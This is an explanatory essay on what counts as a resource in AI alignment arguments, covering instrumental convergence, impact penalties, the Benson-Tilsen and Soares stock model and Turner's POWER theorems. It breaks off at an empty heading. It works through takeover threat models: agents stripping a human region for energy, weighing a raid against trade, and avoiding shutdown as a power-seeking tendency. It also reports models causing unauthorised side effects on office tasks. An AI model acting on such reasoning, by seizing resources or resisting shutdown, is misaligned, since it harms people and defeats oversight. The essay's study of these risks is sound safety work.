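# What counts as a resource for an AI system, and why alignment arguments depend on the answer

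## What a resource is, and three alignment arguments that use the idea

A resource, in the loosest sense, is something useful for many different goals. Fuel, a screwdriver, a password, a loyal ally and a free evening can all be called resources, but they differ in several ways. Driving uses up fuel, while a screwdriver is about as good after a job as before it. Someone who shares a password still has it. You can't give a free evening to a neighbour or save it for next week. We can measure fuel in litres and evenings in hours, but there is no unit for loyalty. An ally may also have goals of their own.

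Several arguments in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, depend on the idea of a resource. Researchers have argued that capable AI systems will gather resources almost whatever their goals are. They have tried to design systems that leave the resources around them alone. They have also argued that a capable system will not waste the resources it has. But they do not always mean the same thing by "resource", and some of these conclusions hold under one meaning but not another.

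### Agents, goals and value

In this literature, an agent is any system, such as a person or a chess program, that chooses actions based on the results it expects. An agent values a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal because it helps with something else, as savings help with buying a house.

A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Most actions could turn out in several ways, so the agent calculates an action's expected utility by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results. For example, a plan with a one-in-four chance of an outcome worth 8, and otherwise an outcome worth 0, has an expected utility of 2.

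Much of the formal work uses a Markov decision process, a model of choice made of states, actions and the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use the standard version. It also has a reward function $R$, which attaches a number to taking a given action in a given state, and a discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, which makes later reward count for less. The optimal value of a state is the most discounted reward an agent can expect to collect from there:

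$$V^*_R(s) = \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ \pi\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state. Suppose a robot earns a single reward of 1 for entering a locked storeroom, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the robot has the key and is two steps from the reward, the value is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. If fetching the key takes five extra steps, the value drops to $0.9^7$, or about 0.48. If there is no key, the value is zero.

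The model contains only states, actions, probabilities and rewards, and none of them is labelled a resource. If the key is a resource, that is because holding it raises the optimal value for many reward functions, such as ones that reward fetching a box from the storeroom, cleaning the storeroom or checking its thermometer. The key is worth nothing to a robot rewarded only for standing still.

### Why most goals would favour gathering resources

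The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its first well-known form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be there unless something explicitly counteracts them. Such systems would model and improve themselves, represent their goals as utility functions, protect those functions from tampering, protect themselves from harm, acquire resources, and use them efficiently.

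For resources, the reason is physical. Every computation and every action takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), and "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources". *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes that sentence and uses it as its central example. The physics is not in dispute. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) likewise treats time, energy, entropy and free energy as what computational work requires.

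*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives a version of Omohundro's favourite illustration, a chess robot whose utility function rewards only winning games against good players. More computing power would improve the robot's search, and money would pay for chess books and tutors, so breaking into computers and robbing banks would both serve its goal. The list of resources has grown, and one argument now covers three rather different kinds. Matter and free energy are useful because of physics, while money is useful because other people accept it. Information, which systems in the 2013 text also acquire by trade or spying, takes almost no effort to copy.

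The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument into the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that some instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goals, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists five such goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. Critics have since attacked the inference that agents will pursue these goals because they are useful. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People don't need a drive to file tax returns, for example; they file because not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

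Bostrom gives two reasons why a very capable system with no rivals might not stop at the modest stock of resources needed to run its own computations. First, mature technology can turn matter and energy into almost anything, including faster computers, backups and defences. Second, getting more resources would take less and less of what the system already had, because one self-reproducing space probe could start an expansion that then supplied its own resources. Even an agent that cared only about a small region of space could use distant matter to guard that region or to calculate better ways to use it. An agent whose final goal was to make 32 paperclips could keep checking that there really were 32. The checks would yield less and less, but the agent would continue as long as using the resources had no downside for it and it had nothing better to do.

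Bostrom attaches conditions to these reasons. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks efficient technology, and an agent that arrives after its rivals have taken everything may have nothing left to gather. Information has value to an agent only if it could change the agent's decisions, however useful it might be to another agent. In the usual formal model, the value of a piece of information is the expected value of the best choice made with it, minus that of the best choice made without it.

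Arbital adds that resource gathering is convergent only if no strategy without it does better for most goals. Being better than doing nothing is not enough. A $20,000 plane ticket gets a traveller to San Francisco, but so does a $400 one. Arbital also gives a sufficient condition for an agent to use every joule within reach: for every plan, another plan uses one more joule and has higher expected utility. Making paperclips plausibly meets this condition. So does keeping a button pressed for as long as possible, because another star's worth of energy would make the fortress around the button slightly stronger.

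In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh distinguish a weak claim, that a generic AI design could end up with Omohundro's drives, from a strong one, that it very likely would. They find the weak claim nearly certain, but the strong one needs further assumptions, such as that the system's goals are simple enough for it to sacrifice everything else to them. As evidence against the strong claim, they point out that many people turn down high-powered careers. This example seems weaker than it looks, because if free time counts as a resource, someone who gives up a salary for free evenings has traded one resource for another rather than declined to gather resources.

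### Leaving the world as it was

The second line of thought starts with an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room and a vase stands in the way. If the reward mentions only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage the electrical sockets or the walls, and nobody can list everything worth protecting. Impact regularisation tries to avoid the need for a list by subtracting from the agent's reward an impact penalty for changing the world more than the task requires. *Low impact agency* (2023) gives the general form as maximising $V - \mu P$, where $V$ is the value of the task, $P$ the penalty and $\mu$ its weight. The weight must be low enough that the agent still acts and high enough that it doesn't break the vase.

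The idea of a resource becomes relevant when someone has to decide which changes matter. Some changes, such as the movement of a clock's hands, concern no one. For Turner and colleagues, a change matters when it alters what an agent is able to achieve. In their example, a factory robot breaks an expensive machine that could have made many kinds of widget. The loss gets in the way of many objectives, including ones the designers have not thought of yet, so the machine is a resource in the same sense as the storeroom key. Turner and colleagues measure the robot's own ability to pursue various goals, hoping that this also protects the goal its designers meant. But a change can affect the robot's abilities differently from those of a person standing next to the machine.

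AI systems still cause unauthorised side effects in everyday work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) ran 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and found such side effects in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 12.8% among runs that met the user's goal, so meeting the goal did not guarantee that the model had left everything else alone. The rate was highest when instructions were unclear, but it still averaged 8.4% on tasks whose traps did not depend on ambiguity.

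Impact penalties also bear directly on Omohundro's argument. According to Arbital, an agent should take only the minimum resources it needs if it has an impact penalty and can also satisfy its goals within a bounded region and with bounded effort. Both conditions are necessary. Writing down such a penalty is not enough to make it work. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) points out that a formula for the desired motivation does not tell anyone how to train a system to have it.

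### Not wasting what one has

Coherence arguments claim that irrational agents waste resources. Omohundro used one to explain why advanced systems would end up with utility functions. An agent that does not act as if it maximised expected utility is open to exploitation, which *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) describes as meaning that it "loses resources with no compensating benefit, according to its own values". Somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can travel in circles, spending time and energy on every leg without ending up better off. In a money pump, a clever opponent charges for each trip. According to the argument, a capable agent would notice such losses and remove their cause, until it behaved like an expected-utility maximiser.

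Coherence arguments use resources differently. Omohundro and Bostrom start from goals and conclude that resources would be useful. A coherence argument starts with something the agent would rather not lose, and infers the agent's preferences from how it spends that thing. If the circular traveller has nothing it would rather not lose, it wastes nothing by going in circles, and doing so need not be a mistake.

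The conclusion is also contested. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) finds some pressure towards coherence in these arguments, but no proof that advanced systems must be coherent or have goals. *There are no coherence theorems* goes further and rejects the premise that failing to maximise expected utility makes an agent liable to choose strategies plainly worse than others available to it. Bostrom notes that an agent with slightly inconsistent beliefs loses little if it never meets a clever bookmaker.

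### Four questions for any definition

Using a resource may or may not consume it. Energy used on one task is gone for the next, so a plan can waste it, but a map can be read any number of times without being used up. A resource can be wasted only if it runs down with use or, like an hour of machine time, passes whether or not anyone uses it.

It also matters whether one party can have a resource without depriving another. The chess robot does harm because a hijacked computer stops doing its owner's work and stolen money is gone from the bank. If the robot had copied a library of old games, the library would still have them. Much of the worry about resource-seeking AI is about things that only one party can have. Secrets fall in between, because they are easy to copy but lose value as the copies spread.

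Whether something is a resource also depends on whose goals it is useful for. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but Bostrom observes that handloom weavers may still have had good reason to oppose them. A definition that appeals to "many goals" has to specify which goals count and how to weight them, and different choices can produce different lists of resources.

Finally, whether something counts as a resource can depend on who controls it. An AI system running on rented servers uses computing power that its operator can switch off. Those servers count if we are measuring what the system can do today, but not if we are measuring what it could keep against opposition. The same difficulty arises with allies, who can stop helping whenever they choose.

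### When a trained network represents a resource

The agents discussed so far are abstract, with goals written down in advance. Engineers do not write a utility function into a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems. They adjust its many internal numbers until it performs well, so experiments are needed to find out whether the resulting network treats anything as a resource. Two tools for this are probes and steering. A probe is a simple predictor trained to estimate some quantity from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Steering means changing those activations along a chosen direction to see how the network's behaviour changes.

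Suppose a network controls a delivery robot with a battery. We would want three kinds of evidence before saying that the network represents charge as a resource. First, the network should encode the amount of charge, so that a probe can recover it in situations the probe was not trained on. Second, the network should treat charge as useful for more than one task, such as delivering parcels and sweeping the floor, and as less important when the trip is short. Third, the encoding should affect what the robot does. If researchers steer the activations towards "nearly empty" while the battery is full, the robot should turn back to its charger.

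Each test rules out something that the other two would allow. A fuel gauge encodes an amount but doesn't act on it. A thermostat registers a temperature and acts on it, but for only one purpose. A network rewarded for collecting coins may track them closely and do a great deal to get them, but coins are then its goal, and it need not have any further use for them. Steering is needed because a probe can succeed on information that the network contains but never uses. Evidence of value for more than one end is probably the hardest to get, because it requires a network that can do at least two tasks and a resource that both tasks use.

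## Matter and energy as stocks: the Benson-Tilsen and Soares model

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that agents with very different goals would gather matter and energy. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved part of that argument in a small mathematical model. They did the work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. In their model, a resource is anything an agent can hold that makes further actions available to it, such as fuel, or a machine or technique that some action requires.

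### Regions, actions and resources

The model universe consists of $n$ regions. At each time step, region $i$ is in some state $s_i$ and the agent takes an action $a_i$ there. The region's next state depends only on its current state and that action, so actions in one region don't directly affect the others.

Resources connect the regions. At time $t$ the agent holds a set of resources $R^t$, which it divides among the regions, keeping some in reserve if it likes. It can't send the same resource to two places at once. What it sends to a region determines which actions it can take there, and an action may use resources up, give them back or produce new ones. At the next step the agent holds its reserve plus whatever came back:

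$$R^{t+1} = \Big(R^t \setminus \bigcup_i R^t_i\Big) \;\cup\; \bigcup_i T^R_i(R^t_i, a_i, s_i)$$

In this formula, $R^t_i$ is what the agent sent to region $i$, and $T^R_i$ is the rule that determines what comes back. A strategy is a complete list of actions and allocations up to when the agent halts. The strategy is feasible if the agent always has the resources its next actions need.

The agent's utility is a sum over regions, and only the final state counts:

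$$U(s) = \sum_i U_i(s_i)$$

The agent chooses the feasible strategy with the highest utility. It is indifferent to a region if $U_i$ is the same for every state that region could be in. Suppose people live in a region H, and the agent is indifferent to H. The physicist Frank Tipler had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted to know when that would be true.

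### The theorem

The theorem relies on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch, a course of action within one region that returns everything the agent put in at every step, and something extra at some step. Their example is solar panels, which eventually return the energy used to build them. Strictly, panels qualify only if one time step is long enough to both build them and recover that energy, because the definition does not allow the agent's stock to fall in between.

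Let $u$ be the highest utility the agent can get from all the other regions without taking any resources from H. The theorem has three conditions:

- Some plan for the other regions would bring more than $u$, given extra resources.
- A cheap lunch in H would supply those resources when the plan needs them.
- The cheap lunch itself uses only resources that the plan leaves idle.

If these conditions hold and the agent is indifferent to H, every optimal strategy takes resources from H.

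The proof combines the plan with the cheap lunch. This is feasible because the lunch supplies what the plan lacks and doesn't compete with it for anything. The combined strategy yields more than $u$ from the other regions, plus the constant amount H contributes. A strategy that takes nothing from H yields at most $u$ plus the same constant, so it can't be optimal. The proof assumes nothing about what the agent wants in the other regions, except that more resources would help it get more.

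Another theorem covers an agent that does care about H. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference that any change in H could make to the agent's utility. If the plan beats $u$ by more than $\Delta$, every optimal strategy still takes resources from H.

The theorem guarantees only that at least one action in H yields new resources, and that action might yield a single unit. Buying resources also counts, since the theorem concerns only what the agent ends up holding.

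Benson-Tilsen and Soares get a stronger result in a special case, the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of $m$ bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means disordered. Burning a 0 or a 1 permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy, which can change a 0 to a 1 elsewhere. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, weighted by region. If H has zero weight and the other regions start with at least $m$ zeros, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in H or all but one. If H has positive weight, the agent still leaves at most one 0 there and turns the other 0s into 1s or burns them. In both cases, people who cared about the original pattern would probably lose it.

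### A worked example

Suppose there are two regions, a factory F and a human region H. The agent starts with 120 units of energy. Each unit it uses in F makes one paperclip, and its utility is the number of paperclips in F at the end. H contains 100 units of energy, and extracting them uses $c$ units. The agent makes 120 paperclips if it leaves H alone and $220 - c$ if it extracts H's energy.

| Cost of stripping H | Paperclips if the agent strips H | Gain over leaving H alone |
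| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 210 | 90 |
| 50 | 170 | 50 |
| 90 | 130 | 10 |
| 100 | 120 | 0 |
| 110 | 110 | −10 |

The agent strips H whenever the cost is below 100. At exactly 100 it has no preference, and above 100 it leaves H alone. Its starting stock makes no difference, since even with a million units from other places, it would still gain 90 by stripping H at a cost of 10. This is the reply to Tipler, and Soares later put it more plainly in *But why would the AI kill us?* He argues that an indifferent AI can harvest both the sun and the biosphere, so it would harvest the biosphere if the energy there exceeds the energy needed to extract it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it does. They cite estimates of about $10^8$ joules of chemical energy in the plants and other biomass on an average square metre of land, roughly ten days' worth of the sunlight falling there.

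An agent usually extracts only some of the available resources. Suppose extracting each of the first 60 units in H uses 0.2 units, each of the next 30 uses 0.8, and each of the last 10 uses 1.5. The agent takes 90 units and leaves 10, which is too few for people who need 50 to live.

An agent that would give up 30 paperclips to keep H as it is leaves H alone once stripping it would use up more than 70. Abundance can matter when an agent places some value on H. One that would sacrifice a ten-thousandth of its output for H would strip H if it had 120 units elsewhere, but not if it had a million, because a ten-thousandth of a million is 100 and stripping H gains only 90. So the argument that resources are plentiful has some force if the agent cares a little about people, but fails if it doesn't care about them at all.

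### If energy leaks, stays put or has no use

The example assumes that the energy can be stored until the agent needs it, can be moved anywhere, is useful in F, and is undefended. Each of these assumptions affects the result.

The model assumes that resources can be held in reserve without losses or upkeep. If 40% of the energy leaked away before the agent could use it, only 60 of H's 100 units would reach the factory, and the agent would leave H alone if taking them used more than 60 units. Information also differs from a stock because copying it leaves the original in place, so an agent that copied every library in H would satisfy the theorem's conclusion without taking a book from anyone.

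The model also lets the agent use its resources in any region. Some energy is hard to move, such as the heat in warm seawater. If H's energy could do work only inside H, it would make no paperclips in F, and an agent that valued only those paperclips would have no use for it. An agent that valued paperclips anywhere would not be indifferent to H, and could build a factory there.

The theorem strictly requires only that resources improve at least one plan, not that they be useful everywhere. If H held only timber and the factory needed steel, the agent would gain nothing by taking the timber. But usefulness depends on technology. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) models a paperclip-making AI that can invest in ways of making paperclips from more kinds of material, and does so until one more unit invested brings in only one more usable unit. In the timber example,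 if building a conversion plant took 30 units and extraction used 10, the agent would still gain 60.

The model also assumes that only the final state counts, so the agent loses nothing by waiting. If its machines are busy in the asteroid belt, it can strip H when they are free. An agent that wanted its paperclips soon might never find it worthwhile to strip H.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the general principle behind the model, that adding options can't reduce the best result an agent can expect as long as the old options remain as easy to use and as valuable as before. Acquiring resources in practice often breaks this condition, because it takes time, changes the environment and provokes other people to respond.

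### When trade is cheaper than taking

Nobody in H resists in the example. The model can include resistance only as part of the rule for how H responds to the agent's actions, and only to the extent that the agent can predict it.

Suppose that a raid on H uses 10 units, and that if it fails, the people there destroy everything the agent has. Success yields 210 paperclips and failure none, so the raid is better than staying at home with 120 only if its chance of success is above 57%. Now suppose the people would also trade their 100 units for machines that the agent can build with 60 units. Trade yields 160 paperclips for certain, so the raid is better only if its chance of success is above 76%. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, made the same argument about AI systems that could plausibly, but not confidently, threaten humanity. Even if the raid were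 certain to succeed, trade would be better if the raid took more than 60 units.

Acquiring power may also use up resources. In Gans's model, an AI that must use resources to become stronger eventually takes everything if each increase in strength brings in more than it uses. But if it can become stronger only by building a more powerful specialist AI, it faces the same control problem its makers faced, and Gans concludes that it would refrain from building one. This conclusion assumes that the AI can't improve itself directly.

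Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their agent would trade whenever trade brought more than force. Their worry is about an agent so powerful that force is cheap. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that even such an agent would often hold back. In Thompson's model, a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare wants zinc that people own. If people can credibly punish theft, it buys the zinc. If they can't, it can steal everything now, worth $S$, and receive only a small amount $s$ in each later period, because people flee to a rival's territory or stop producing much. Or it can take a moderate amount $T$ in every period. It chooses moderation if

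$$\delta(S - s) \geq S - T$$

where $\delta$ is its discount factor. With $S = 100$, $T = 40$ and $s = 10$, moderation pays if $\delta$ is at least two-thirds. Even a superintelligence with only one chance to steal might have to pay in advance, because people could refuse to produce more than they need to survive.

Thompson's argument applies when an AI wants something people must keep producing, such as zinc, because they can threaten to stop. The sunlight falling on their fields and the energy in their forests are there whether they work or not. Thompson answers that a superintelligence would leave routine production to people because it would have better uses for its computing power. This relies on the principle of comparative advantage, under which two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. But as *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* points out,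 the principle gives the stronger party a reason to trade only if the weaker party's property is already protected. Otherwise, the stronger party may gain more by taking the land and energy than by trading with the people who live there. Soares adds that a capable enough AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

### Goals that a modest amount would satisfy

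The example also assumes that another paperclip is always worth having. If 100 paperclips were enough, an agent with 120 units would have no reason to take anything from H if doing so used any energy. If it wanted 150 and extraction used 0.1 units of energy per unit taken, it would take about 33 of H's 100 units. In Gans's model, an AI stronger than everyone else takes everything if its utility keeps rising until it has all the resources. If its utility levels off before then, it leaves some for others.

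A limit on utility does not protect H by itself. Suppose the utility of $x$ paperclips is $1 - e^{-x/50}$, which gets ever closer to 1 but never stops rising. Stripping H uses up 10 units but raises the agent's utility from 0.909 to 0.985, so an agent indifferent to H still does it. The limit makes a difference if the agent also cares about H, because a concern worth 0.1 is then enough to protect it. With the original utility, that concern would have to be worth 90 paperclips, three-quarters of what the agent could make without H.

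An agent whose goal has a fixed target may also keep seeking resources after reaching it. Bostrom's agent with a goal of 32 paperclips could take H's energy just to keep recounting them if it were indifferent to H.

### Is the result built in?

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad thinks the theorems add little, because we already knew that agents who care nothing for humanity will treat it badly. He compares them to a coffee drinker who grinds up beans each day with little concern for how the beans fare. The theorems also give no reason to expect such agents. The Bit Universe model takes its weights as given, and designers could give the human region a large weight, which would lead the agent to move resources into it. Thorstad also suggests simple remedies, such as multiplying the utility of each action by the probability that people would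 judge it not to be catastrophic.

Another objection is that any agent that manages resources will sometimes move them, but this falls far short of taking enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad (2026) raises it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, mainly against later theorems about keeping options open. It applies here too, because taking a single unit from H is enough to satisfy the theorem.

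Thorstad seems right that the result depends mostly on the agent's indifference to H. The suggestion about weights is less convincing, because an agent in the Bit Universe that gives H a large weight fills it with 1s, whatever pattern the people there preferred. Designers would need to describe a good outcome correctly as well as choose the right weight, and the theorems don't establish how hard that is.

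Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the mathematics is not difficult and that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious, but they see the value in making the assumptions explicit. Anyone who thinks a powerful AI would leave people alone can now say which condition fails. Perhaps extraction takes too many resources, or the agent values H enough. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the work, includes the condition on extraction in its summary. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that we could either avoid building powerful agents that maximise a utility function or give them one that values the human region in the right way. They acknowledge that their agent is more or less omniscient and stands outside the world it acts on, so we can't use the model to predict when a real system, with limited knowledge and computing power, would start to behave like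 this.

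## Options as a resource: POWER and empowerment

Benson-Tilsen and Soares include resources explicitly in their model. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, leave them out and use an ordinary Markov decision process. They ask how well an agent could do from each state, averaged over many goals it might have. This follows what philosophers call the dispositional view of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. On this approach, a resource is anything that puts an agent in a state from which it can achieve more, such as a full tank, a password or a position next to an unlocked door.

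### Averaging over goals

In this model rewards belong to states. The POWER of a state $s$ is

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over reward functions and $V^*_R$ is optimal value, as before. To calculate it, draw a reward function at random, work out the most an agent could collect from $s$, and take away the reward for $s$ itself. Then average over all the reward functions and rescale.

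The definition subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and collects that reward whatever it does next, so the reward does not measure its control over the future. The scaling keeps the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. An agent that gets 0.5 at every step collects 5 in all if $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 50 if $\gamma$ is 0.99, although its situation is the same. After the subtraction, the weights on the remaining steps are $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$, which sum to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Dividing by that sum gives a weighted average reward per step, which is 0.5 in both cases.

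Turner and colleagues illustrate the measure with a small environment in which every state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. At a dead end the agent can only stay where it is. The reward there averages 1/2, so the POWER of the dead end is 1/2.

An agent at state A can settle permanently either there or in a neighbouring state, A′. An optimal agent settles in whichever state has the higher reward, and the larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so A has a POWER of 2/3.

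State B also has a neighbour, B′, but the agent can't stay at B′ and has to come straight back. If B′ has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only every other step. In each pair of steps, it gets the better of the two rewards once, which averages 2/3, and then B's own reward, which averages 1/2. Weighting the later step by $\gamma$ gives

$$\mathrm{POWER}(B,\gamma) = \frac{\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma}{1+\gamma}$$

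This is 0.61 for $\gamma = 0.5$ and 0.59 for $\gamma = 0.9$. It approaches 2/3 as $\gamma$ approaches 0, because the agent then gives almost no weight to anything after the next step, including having to come back.

Each extra option raises POWER by less than the one before. The best of $n$ uniform draws averages $n/(n+1)$, so a third place to settle raises POWER from 0.67 to 0.75, while the hundredth adds about 0.0001. By contrast, the paperclip maker in the stock model gained as much from its millionth unit of energy as from its first. Turner and colleagues also prove that, when rewards lie between 0 and 1, two states have POWER within $1-\gamma$ of each other if the agent can move from either to the other in one step. A patient agent, with $\gamma$ close to 1, therefore has nearly as much POWER one reversible step away from holding a resource as it does when holding it.

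Money raises an agent's POWER only by letting the agent reach states it couldn't otherwise reach. A thousand dollars in cash, for example, can buy a flight or a faster computer. On an uninhabited island, where the agent can't spend it, the same cash should add nothing to its POWER.

Under the formula, however, even worthless banknotes can increase POWER. Suppose the castaway has 1,000 notes and can't change anything else on the island, but the modeller treats each possible number of notes as a separate state with an independent reward. The castaway can burn notes one at a time and stop at whichever number has the highest reward. With 1,001 places to stop, a patient castaway's POWER rises from 1/2 to about 0.999. So whether worthless paper is a resource depends on how the modeller divides the world into states and distributes rewards over them.

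### What "most reward functions" means

A distribution that puts all its reward on the dead end gives the dead end the highest POWER of any state. Turner and colleagues therefore need a way to compare states that doesn't depend on one distribution. They compare each reward function with its permutations, which assign the same rewards to different states.

From B, an agent can stay or alternate between B and B′. From A, it can likewise stay or alternate between A and A′, but it can also move to A′ and stay there. A's options therefore contain a relabelled copy of B's, plus one more.

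A reward function that gives 1 to B and B′ and 0 to everything else makes B worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ and A worth 0. Swapping the rewards of A and B, and those of A′ and B′, makes A worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ and B worth 0. The same swap turns every reward function that favours B into one that favours A, and it never turns two different functions into the same one. The permutations of a reward function that favour B can therefore never outnumber those that favour A.

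"Most" means that, for any list of rewards, at least as many of its permutations strictly favour A as strictly favour B. An even split would satisfy this definition, although A's extra option here means that, for some lists, more permutations strictly favour A than B. The count also gives every permutation equal weight. Turner and colleagues accept that people may be more likely to specify some permutations than others. Someone who wants a clean floor, for example, doesn't assign rewards to the states of a house at random. Thorstad also disputes what the theorems show about real systems.

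A similar argument applies to actions. Suppose going right leads to a copy of everything on the left, plus something extra, and the agent can reach each side only by going that way. Then going right is optimal for most reward functions, whatever the discount factor. Turner and colleagues suggest that, for the same reason, a robot in a room with a vase would tend not to break the vase immediately. But this is a claim about most reward functions, and the box-moving robot described earlier has one particular reward function, which may be an exception.

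### Settling down, and avoiding shutdown

Exact copies are rare in realistic environments. Turner and colleagues get a more widely applicable result for agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, because that average depends only on the pattern an agent settles into, such as staying in one state or going round a cycle. If one group of patterns contains a relabelled copy of another, and neither group shares states with the remaining patterns, agents tend to end up in the larger group.

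Such agents therefore tend not to settle in any particular state when they could settle in several others. If the model represents shutdown as a single state with no exit, most reward functions favour avoiding it. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who would die by going left into a ghost can still reach thousands of patterns by going right. If shutdown were one of 1,000 places to settle, all with independent rewards from the same distribution, it would be the best place for one reward function in 1,000.

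This result depends heavily on modeling shutdown as a single state. After a factory robot shuts down, the factory may keep running, close or change owners, and the robot's goal might depend on which happens. If the model had a separate state for each outcome, and the robot could influence which one followed, shutdown would no longer be one option against hundreds.

A state with more POWER isn't always worth visiting, either. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one road leads directly to two final states, and another leads to a third final state and, less directly, to the same two. With uniform rewards and a very patient agent, the second road leads to more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. Yet the direct road is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions, because the best final state is usually one of the two it leads to, and the detour only delays arrival. An agent that already knows which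 final state it wants may have no use for a resource that keeps others available.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. But their theorems concern one agent in a fixed environment, and they leave open when POWER-seeking takes power from others. An agent's POWER is the same whether it hijacks a computer or copies a library, if both let it reach equivalent states. In the stock model, by contrast, the energy that went to the factory was no longer in the human region.

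### Influence measured in bits

An older measure does not depend on goals. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted one quantity that would explain why a bacterium does better with more sugar around it, a chimpanzee with higher status and a person with more money. Their answer was that all three have more options. Another of their examples was the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players noticed the value of mobility, the number of moves available to them.

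Counting actions isn't enough, because two actions can have the same effect and one action can have several. Klyubin and colleagues instead treat an agent's actions as a message and its later observations as the signal that arrives. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \max_{p(a^n)} I\big(A^n;\, S_{t+n}\big)$$

Here $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions starting at time $t$, and $S_{t+n}$ is what the agent's sensors read $n$ steps later. The mutual information $I$ is the average number of bits the reading carries about the actions. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could do rather than what it usually does.

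If an agent has four buttons and each lights a different lamp, its empowerment is 2 bits, because its choice among the four can be identified from the lamp. If two buttons light a red lamp and the other two light a green one, empowerment is 1 bit, because the four actions have only two effects. If the lamps come on at random, empowerment is zero. If there are only two buttons, each with its own lamp, and the wrong lamp comes on one time in ten, empowerment is about 0.53 bits.

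A blindfolded agent whose only sensors are its eyes also has zero empowerment, even if the lamps work perfectly, because the measure includes only effects that the agent can perceive. It therefore leaves out much of what people call influence. Someone who starts a rumour that changes an election gains no empowerment from it in this sense if they never learn the result.

Empowerment is measured in bits, which don't depend on what is at stake. A choice among four lamp colours and a choice among four countries to live in both count as 2 bits. POWER can be different for the two choices if $\mathcal{D}$ gives the countries more widely varying rewards. But someone has to choose that distribution, and Klyubin and colleagues were trying to avoid designing goals case by case.

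### Where POWER and empowerment disagree

In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable readings the agent could bring about after exactly $n$ steps. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of $n$ is arbitrary and can change the answer. In one of their examples, a state's empowerment depends on whether $n$ is even, so it has no long-run value. The same happens to a robot that starts at its dock, can choose between two rooms, and must return to the dock on every second step. Its empowerment is 1 bit when $n$ is odd, because it could be in either room, and zero when $n$ is even, because it is back at the dock whatever it chose. POWER, by contrast, converges to a single value as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

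Their other example compares two states with equal empowerment at every horizon. Suppose an agent chooses between two jobs this year and will live in one of two cities next year. In one version, each job ties it to a city, and in the other it can choose the job and the city independently. In both versions, two results are possible one year ahead and two are possible two years ahead. But only the agent with independent choices can be sure of getting both its favourite job and its favourite city, and its POWER is higher under most distributions.

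This objection applies to the usual version of empowerment, which uses only a single reading at the end. Klyubin and colleagues also allowed the channel's output to be the whole sequence of readings. Then the independent choices allow four histories, or 2 bits, and the tied ones allow two, or 1 bit. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment could be repaired in much this way, but they think POWER suits Markov decision processes better because it starts from optimal value. Turner (2022) also judges POWER the better measure in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, and it does seem better for predicting what agents with goals will do. Empowerment has the practical advantage that researchers can estimate it from records of behaviour without deciding which goals matter.

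### From optimal agents to trained ones

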